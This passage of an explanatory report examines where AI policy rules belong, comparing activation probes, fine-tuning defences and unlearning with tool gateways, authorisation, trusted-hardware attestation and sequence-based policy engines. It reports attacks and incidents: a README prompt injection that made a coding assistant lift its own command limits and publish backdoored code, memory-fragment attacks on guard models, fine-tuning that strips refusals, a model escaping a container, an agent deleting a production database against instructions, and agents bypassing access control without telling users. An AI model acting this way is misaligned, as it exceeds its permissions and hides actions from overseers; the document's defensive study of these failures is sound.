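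Ansari therefore also rates each mechanism against twelve adversaries, which combine four roles (developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner) with three levels of capability, up to that of a state. All seven enforcement mechanisms can be deployed now, but the table shows how much their protection depends on the adversary. The first four columns of numbers give the number of adversaries in each category.

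| Enforcement mechanism | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable | Against a state that runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and access control | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Inadequate |
| Output filtering and limits on abilities | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Inadequate |
| Limits on where the model runs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Inadequate |
| Rate limits | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | Partial |
| Permissions for an agent's actions | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Inadequate |
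| Authorisation and isolation of tools | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Inadequate |
| Off-switch | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Inadequate |

Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own servers, because it can then ignore the provider's filters and quotas. Three mechanisms offer partial protection in that case: rate limits, cryptographic signatures on tool calls, and proof from trusted hardware of what is running.

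Most of these mechanisms act outside the model. Ansari treats activation monitoring as a research-stage variant of another mechanism, monitoring a model's written reasoning. This is accurate for products customers can buy, but Google has already used its research on probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, as described earlier. The taxonomy is therefore a better guide to what a regulator could find in a provider's public documentation than to what the provider runs internally.

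The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.74 with the weighting Ansari had chosen in advance and 0.53 without weighting. No second rater checked the adversary ratings, including those for state deployers. The ratings for state deployers are still plausible, since a provider's controls can hardly bind someone who doesn't use the provider.

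Internal rules are especially vulnerable to fine-tuning. Ansari notes that someone who can retrain the weights can remove a refusal that exists only in the weights. Controls in the serving software can survive fine-tuning unless the fine-tuner also runs that software, and a provider's external controls can survive unless the fine-tuner controls the whole platform.

A probe falls between these cases. Its code is separate from the weights, so retraining the model doesn't delete it, but retraining can change the input it gets from the weights, even if nobody is trying to defeat the probe.

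### Why a probe goes out of date

A probe's direction is a list of weights for one model's activations. Suppose the probe has w = (1, 0) and a threshold of 3, and a harmful request has the activation (4, 1). The score is 4, so the software refuses. A new model might represent the same request just as clearly but with the two numbers swapped, as (1, 4). The old probe then gives a score of 1, and the software releases the answer. If the new model has three numbers per activation instead of two, the software can't compute the score at all.

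An operator that replaces its model has to collect activations from the new one and fit the probe and its threshold again. The same applies to steering vectors and to the features of a sparse autoencoder. The operator can reuse the labelled examples unless the policy has changed.

It is less obvious what happens to a rule when the operator only adjusts its existing model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied twelve kinds of update to the models without changing the probes. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound dangerous. Testing five versions of each probe at six layers gave 2,520 comparisons.

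The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a final value below 0.70 as a failure.

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did little damage, causing a large drop in 1.9% of cases and no failures. Fine-tuning with an adapter caused a large drop in 43% of cases and a failure in about 14%. Merging the adapter into the main weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the server applies it. Fine-tuning a quantized model did the most damage, causing large drops in 54% of cases.

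Large drops were also more common for some types of probe than others. Across all updates, 57% of the comparisons for personal information showed a large drop, but only 8% of those for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that sound dangerous did. An operator that checked only the AUC could easily miss a loss in detection. For the harmful-request probe, the median fall in AUC was just 0.024, but at a threshold that gives 1% false alarms, the share of harmful requests it detected fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

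The information was usually still in the activations, but along a different direction. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance. Another repair, which realigns the activations without new labels, fixed all 111 cases that needed it in a smaller test. Routine maintenance therefore looks manageable, although the evidence comes from one researcher and two small models.

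### Safeguards that someone else can retrain

A developer that publishes its weights can't maintain a rule in this way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts technical safeguards by stage: training data, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after deployment. The file that people download contains only the results of the first two stages.

Defences that act during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards require control over the fine-tuning (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, *TamperBench*, 2026). A company that offers fine-tuning through its own interface has that control, but the publisher of an open model doesn't.

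Hossain and colleagues tested whether safeguards in the weights survive retraining. They put 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, through nine kinds of tampering. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are. To exclude models that had become harmful but useless, they counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

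Every model, including the defended ones, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 in at least one test. The researchers then added seven defences to each of three models. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, the average score after malicious tampering was 0.85 without a defence and 0.79 with TAR, the most effective defence that left the model usable. TAR had no effect on the other two models. A published version of Llama with TAR did somewhat better in the worst case, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

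The defences were more useful against a deliberately weakened test. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this test, the score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might therefore protect against careless or half-hearted retraining, which would be useful because fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models more harmful. But no defence withstood the full tests. Preliminary tests on undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggest that larger models are just as vulnerable.

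All these defences try to preserve refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. They searched the training data for terms linked to dangerous biology. In one version, they discarded every document that contained at least two such terms, which removed about 8% of the documents from the main training stage. In the other, they used a classifier to review some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

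The resulting models had 6.9 billion parameters and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what O'Brien and colleagues measured for safeguards added after training. This is the strongest result of its kind here, but filtering applies to knowledge that the developer can identify before training. It cannot protect models that already exist, and the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt.

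The two studies tested different things, so the better result for filtering doesn't prove that it would work better in a direct comparison. But the result is consistent with the earlier findings on unlearning, where hazardous knowledge often came back after further training.

Developers have begun to use such methods. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss open models. OpenAI reported that even maliciously fine-tuned versions did not reach its threshold for high capability, but this doesn't show that the models' refusals survived the fine-tuning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists the real-world effectiveness of these safeguards as a gap in the evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the research as promising but not yet robust.

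The claims also need independent testing. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that they resist only several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends judging an open model by the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. A refusal rate measured on the day of release is a poor guide to that harm.

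*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a developer can meet the more demanding goal of stopping a model from later learning a forbidden ability from new data, while keeping it useful for everything else. Such a safeguard would have to control how other people's training changes the model, as well as what the model knows at release.

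### What the law asks for

The main legal instruments in Europe and the US mostly require outcomes or procedures and let companies choose the technique. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, including by interrupting it with a stop button or a similar procedure. A rule that reads activations and stops the answer might help meet this requirement, as would a switch that disconnects the server.

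The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari points out that both this threshold and the former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ exclude the computation a model uses to answer requests.

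The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show compliance, is more specific about methods. Its examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, and filtering inputs and outputs. These are only examples, and the developer has to choose suitable measures and make them robust enough against jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning for the way it releases the model. The TamperBench results suggest that this standard is hard to meet for models with open weights.

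Under the right to erasure in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. The law doesn't specify how this right applies to a model's weights, or whether suppressing the data would be enough. Data protection law could also restrict internal rules, because a probe that scores every request is a form of monitoring. Ansari considers it unresolved whether privacy law allows individual requests to be monitored in as much detail as effective enforcement would need.

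US deletion orders come closest to prescribing what happens to the weights. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and videos. Such an order requires the company to delete the whole model, so unlearning would not satisfy it.

A company could therefore use a probe for the example rule as part of its compliance, but none of these instruments would require one. A regulator would have more reason to ask whether the rule works and is still running.

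### How an outsider could check

The operator's own records are the easiest evidence to obtain. They can show which rule fired and with what score, but an operator that wants to mislead an auditor could edit them or log a check that never happened. A digital signature prevents later changes but doesn't prove that the original entry was true.

Trusted hardware can provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the operating system can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how the hardware measures the code loaded into this area and signs a report of the measurement. An outsider can check the report from a distance, a procedure called remote attestation.

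Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this to prove that an AI agent's answer had passed through a particular safety filter. The filter's code is public and the agent's is private. When the software starts, the hardware computes m, a short fingerprint, or hash, of the filter program. For a request x and an answer r, it then signs

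(m, Hash(x, r)).

The user checks the signature, compares m with the fingerprint of the public code, and computes the hash of the request and answer. If someone has changed the filter, m won't match, and if someone has changed the answer, the second hash won't match. The check detected all 210 simulated attempts to alter the filter, the answer or the signed report.

In these tests, the filter and the agent took 25 to 38% longer with the protection than without it. Creating the signed report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. The protected server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary server that could run the agent.

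The proof shows only that the filter ran. The answer may still be unsafe, since the content filter caught 54% of unsafe material in the experiment. A dishonest developer could also design an agent whose answers get past the public filter.

This filter works at the boundary, and the language model ran on an outside company's servers. To prove that an internal rule ran, the attestation would have to cover the weights, the detector, the threshold and the software that withholds the answer. Leaving out that software would allow the serving faults described earlier.

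Two other designs use signatures to link these pieces. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) signs a record of the model, its inputs and its output, and includes that record in the signature on a monitor's verdict. This prevents the operator from presenting a favourable verdict on one answer as a verdict on another. *KNOX* (2026) signs the policy together with the prompt, the applicable regulations and the stopping condition, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy. The signed record for an internal rule could likewise include a hash of the probe and its threshold.

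Some of the necessary hardware exists. Nvidia documents protected computing for its H100 and B200 chips, but Ansari found that none of the four vendors offers it through its model interface, and therefore rates attested inference as near-term. A mathematical proof that a model ran correctly would not require trusting a chip maker, but producing one for a large model is still far too slow.

An outsider without access to any of this can still test the model by sending it requests. If a rule fails on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%, so 300 tests without a failure are fairly good evidence that the rule fails less than 1% of the time. This evidence applies only to requests like those tested and to the version of the system that answered them.

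Testing also can't show whether a refusal came from a probe, the weights or an ordinary filter. This may not matter to a regulator that cares only about the outcome. The larger problem is that the operator could change the model or switch the rule off the day after the test. Attestation addresses this by letting users check that they are getting the same weights, detector and threshold that the auditor tested. They still have to trust the hardware maker, and a state might be able to compromise the signing keys.

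## When does a rule belong at the boundary instead?

A rule belongs at the boundary when ordinary software can check its condition exactly. Software can look up who sent a request, or detect that an agent is about to delete a database, without estimating what anything means. (An agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with tools such as email or a web browser.) Putting a rule about meaning at the boundary helps less, because a filter there has to estimate meaning, just as a probe does.

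### Matching the enforcement to the policy

Baracaldo sorts policies by how precisely they are defined, from strict to fuzzy, and enforcement by how reliably it works, from hard to soft. She treats where enforcement happens in the application as a separate question. Her main recommendation is to use hard enforcement whenever a policy is defined precisely enough to allow it.

The rule "Remove social security numbers" is precise enough for a program to enforce by searching a text for the pattern of digits. A policy against sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily, is too vague for that because researchers are still working out what counts as sycophancy. No deterministic method prevents it, so Baracaldo accepts steering, a soft method, as the best available. She considers the problem serious and cites cases in which conversations with chatbots led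 people into delusions that put lives at risk.

Baracaldo warns against soft enforcement of a precise policy. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, which holds a running service's live data, despite clear instructions not to change anything. Baracaldo calls such instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the model may or may not follow them. A hard rule could have made the database reject delete commands from the agent's account. The model might still have issued the command, but it would have failed.

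A probe would also have been a poor choice here, because even one that caught 99 of every 100 attempts to delete a database would eventually miss one.

Hard enforcement guarantees only that the software applies the rule as written. Baracaldo describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each new context and a deterministic program enforces it. If the model writes a bad policy, the program will reliably enforce it.

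Enforcement at the boundary isn't always hard. Llama Guard 3 works at the boundary when it filters a model's answers, but its enforcement is soft because it is itself a language model. Moving a vague rule from a probe to such a filter doesn't make the rule exact.

### A stronger model is still one layer

Developers can train a model to follow a policy more reliably, or make it unlearn what the policy forbids. According to Baracaldo, further training reduces a language model's random errors and its weakness to jailbreaks, but no known method eliminates them. She therefore treats even a strengthened model as one layer of defence that needs others around it, and she advises against using a model to guard itself.

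Models can also cause damage when nobody is attacking them. Baracaldo cites a 2026 study by Jha and colleagues in which agents ran into simple simulated errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of these runs, the agent then did something dangerous, such as exploring systems without permission or getting around access control. In more than half of those dangerous runs, the agent never reported this to the user.

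Adding more language models as guards doesn't necessarily help. An attack called FragFuse splits a forbidden instruction into fragments and mixes them with harmless text in an agent's long-term memory. According to Baracaldo, it defeated both access rules written into prompts and three systems that use language models to guard agents.

A probe is only partly a second layer, because it will probably also fail on a request that the model misinterprets. A filter with its own weights is more independent, which may be why less got through when Zhang and colleagues added such a filter to their internal rule.

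### Why authorisation stays outside the model

Authorisation means deciding whether a particular person or program may do a particular thing. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose partners include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, published a 2026 article subtitled "Why authorization can't live inside the model". Baracaldo cites the article for a design in which the application calls a separate checking program at fixed points.

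Srinivasan and Rao (2026), in *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*, explain the problem behind the coalition's advice on agents. Traditional security relies on software being able to keep instructions apart from data. A language model receives both as text, so it can follow instructions contained in a document that it reads as data.

A vulnerability found in 2025 in Kilo Code, a coding assistant, let an attacker use instructions hidden in a project's README file to change which commands the assistant could run. After reading the file, the assistant would edit its own configuration to allow commands that its settings had blocked. It could then publish code containing a backdoor for the attacker, without asking the user. The coalition responds that natural-language instructions must not be able to change an agent's permissions, and that technical controls should enforce those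 permissions rather than a written policy.

The same reasoning applies to rules that read activations, because anyone who supplies some of the text has some influence over a probe's score. That influence is unavoidable when the rule is about the text itself, but a rule about who the user is can avoid it. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025) recommends that the back-end software tie the user's permissions to the model's tool calls and never expose this mechanism to the context window, the text that the model can read.

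Government advice seems to support this. According to the FedScoop commentary *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, NIST noted in August 2026 that model-level guardrails are not sufficient by themselves.

Authorisation outside the model can fail too. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens that connected Drift, a chatbot platform, to its customers' accounts at the software company Salesforce. They searched the data of more than 700 organisations over ten days. Srinivasan and Rao point out that every action was a valid call through a trusted connection, so the attack looked like Drift's normal work. The tokens had no expiry date and no limit on their scope.

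The Coalition for Secure AI has proposed ways to make such thefts less useful. Its *After RSAC 2026* (2026) recommends that each system exchange the token it receives for a new one at every trust boundary, instead of passing the old one along. A draft standard from the coalition (2026) would connect three facts about an action: whom the agent represents, what authority that person has given it, and which running copy of the agent is acting. A company that makes an exception for security staff could then give an employee's agent less authority than the employee has.

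### The requirements for a reference monitor

Since the 1970s, security engineers have used the term "reference monitor" for a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. It has to meet three requirements:

- it runs on every attempt, with no way around it
- the people and programs that it controls cannot tamper with it
- it is small enough for someone to check completely

The table applies these requirements to the four kinds of internal intervention and to a tool gateway, a program at the boundary that handles all of an agent's tool calls.

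| Mechanism | Does it always run? | Can it resist tampering? | Is it small enough to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and stop | Yes, if the software refuses whenever a check fails to run | Users can't edit the detector, but their wording affects its score | The detector is, but the network that supplies its input isn't |
| Change activations | Yes for an unconditional vector, but a condition may be tested only on the prompt | As for read and stop | The vector is, but its effect on later layers isn't |
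| Change weights | Every answer uses the weights, but there is no separate check | Anyone who can retrain the model can weaken the rule | No |
| Switch components | Yes, if every route through the server applies the switch | Yes, if the user's text cannot set the switch | The switch is, but the abilities of the shared weights aren't |
| Tool gateway | Yes, if the agent has no other route to its tools | Yes, if the agent cannot change the gateway's settings | Often |

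Internal rules have the most difficulty with the last column. An engineer can easily check a linear probe and its threshold, but to know which requests the probe will stop, she would also have to understand the billions of weights that produce the activations.

A mechanism at the boundary doesn't automatically meet the requirements. Many agents call their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Srinivasan and Rao warn that agents can also load "skills", which are files of instructions that may include commands, and that a malicious skill can bypass MCP by running these commands directly. This is why the coalition is working on gateways that no tool call can avoid.

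An agent may also break through a boundary by itself. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a test in which a simulated user asked a model to escape from a container, an isolated environment that should have let it reach only a few services. The model developed a multi-step exploit and gained broad internet access. The coalition concludes that companies should treat an agent as an insider threat, like an employee who might misuse legitimate access.

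### Rules about a sequence of actions

Some violations consist of several actions that are each permitted. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email to someone outside the company. Each step may be harmless on its own, but together they may leak confidential data.

Ordinary access control can't express this rule, because it grants or denies each permission regardless of what the agent did earlier. If the agent may read the database and send email, it can leak the data. A content filter could detect a social security number in the email, but not that the agent had read confidential files an hour before.

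Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of four things:

p = π(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation).

The path is the list of steps the agent has taken in this task, and p is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The function is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same p. A separate program, the policy engine, evaluates the function before each step.

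In the simplest case p is always 0 or 1. Suppose the gateway keeps a flag r for each task. The flag starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent reads a restricted table. The rule is

block the action if it sends an email outside the company and r = 1.

An agent preparing a quarterly report first reads public prices, so r stays at 0 and the gateway would still allow an email to a supplier. The agent then reads the restricted sales table, r becomes 1, and the gateway blocks the next external email. The rule still has a gap, because the agent could put the sales figures into a web address and request that page. The rule has to cover every action that can send data out.

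An internal rule can't easily replace this record, because the activations depend only on the text the model is processing. If the context still contains the earlier steps, a probe might detect that the agent has read restricted data. But Kaptein and colleagues report paths of up to thousands of steps, and software often shortens the history of a long task to fit the context.

The record also has to cover several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent and receives information about the deal in return. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself, and neither one's activations contain the other's full history. A policy engine can detect the violation only if it has access to both agents' paths.

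An agent that can write code could also get around checks inside its own program, for example by writing a function that sends email directly instead of using the email tool that the company monitors. The company therefore has to run the gateway and keep its record outside the agent, and the gateway has to be the agent's only connection.

The flag will block some harmless messages, such as a meeting email that the agent tries to send after reading the sales table. The company could ask a person to approve these cases. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers with too many requests and too little time may approve everything, so the policy has to select the cases that need a decision and show the reviewer what led to them. Their paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such rules would interrupt useful work.

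Another rule of this kind depends on where a text comes from. Brauchler argues that a model exposed to untrusted data should have no access to sensitive resources. Under such a rule, an agent that can restart a server would lose that ability as soon as it opened an email from a stranger.

### What a boundary filter lacks

The case for the boundary is weaker when a rule concerns meaning, because a filter there has access only to text. If a user asks for an answer in a private code, the output may contain only letters that are meaningless to the filter, while the activations may still represent what the model is encoding. Reading activations does not always work better, though. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer disguised cyberattack requests than their probe did, even though it read only the text.

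An internal rule can also act sooner, since a probe can stop the model early, while an output filter may have to wait for the finished answer. Some boundary filters avoid the wait by checking the user's message first or reading the answer as the model writes it. A boundary check is early enough for tool calls, because the gateway checks each call before it has any effect.

The strongest argument for an internal rule is probably that it avoids running a second model, which a boundary filter needs to interpret the text. But this argument applies only to vague rules, since looking up a user in a staff record doesn't require a second model.

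A system can use both exact rules and estimates outside the model. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a security design at Alphabet, Google's parent company, that decides on access for each action by a person or an agent. It combines fixed authorisation guarantees with reasoning by an AI system. In a design like this, the fixed rules could set limits that a mistake by the AI system could not exceed.

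### Deciding outside and enforcing inside

With Huang and Singh's private experts, the server decides at the boundary whether the user has permission, and the mask enforces that decision inside the network. The user's text can't affect the mask, so the design follows the coalition's principle that language must not alter permissions. In Baracaldo's terms, the enforcement is hard even though it happens inside the model.

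The design depends on a switch that only the operator can set. Baracaldo mentions activated LoRA, a type of adapter that a special token turns on while the model runs. If an operator used such an adapter for access control and accepted the token from user messages, any user who knew the token could turn the adapter on.

A trusted switch answers the coalition's objection only for access to the private experts. It doesn't control what the shared weights can do or what happens to an answer afterwards. Suppose an agent working for a security staff member uses the private experts to write an attack script, then opens a web page with hidden instructions to email the script to an outsider. The mask has worked correctly, because the staff member is allowed to use those experts. Only a gateway with a record of the agent's earlier actions can reliably block the email.

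### A place for each rule

The table matches common types of rule with places to decide and enforce them.

| Type of rule | Example | Who or what decides | Where to enforce it | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use a resource | This agent may read the database but not change it | Access-control software | Tool gateway or the database itself | Hard |
| Exact words or patterns | Do not mention "Maple" | Text search | Output boundary | Hard for the listed words |
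| Sequence of actions | No external email after reading restricted data | Policy engine with a record of the path | Tool gateway | Hard, if the record is complete |
| Access to restricted training documents | Only the product team may use the Maple plans | User record | Expert or adapter switch inside the model | Hard, if the documents have correct labels |
| Harmful content | No working break-in instructions | Probe, with a separate classifier for unclear cases | Serving software that withholds the answer | Soft |
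| Manner of answering | Avoid sycophancy | No separate decision | Steering or training | Soft |

The example rule about break-in instructions combines two of these types. A probe checks the vague part, whether a text gives working instructions, and a separate classifier handles the unclear cases. Whether the user is on the security staff is an exact question, so the server looks it up in the company's record. The serving software uses both results to decide whether to withhold the answer.

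If the model is part of an agent, the company can make more of the rule exact. It can list the machines its security staff use for tests and have the gateway block the agent from connecting to any others. The gateway doesn't need to determine whether a script works, because the agent can't run it against any machine off the list. A user could still copy the script and run it elsewhere, so the company also needs the probe.

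The administrator would still be locked out if she isn't on the security staff. Hospitals have a similar problem when an emergency doctor needs the chart of another doctor's patient. Baracaldo describes their solution, a "break-the-glass" policy, which in very specific circumstances allows access that the normal rules would deny. The company could let a manager confirm that the administrator is responsible for the router and add her to the record for an hour. The server could check this exception exactly, and nobody would have to change the probe.
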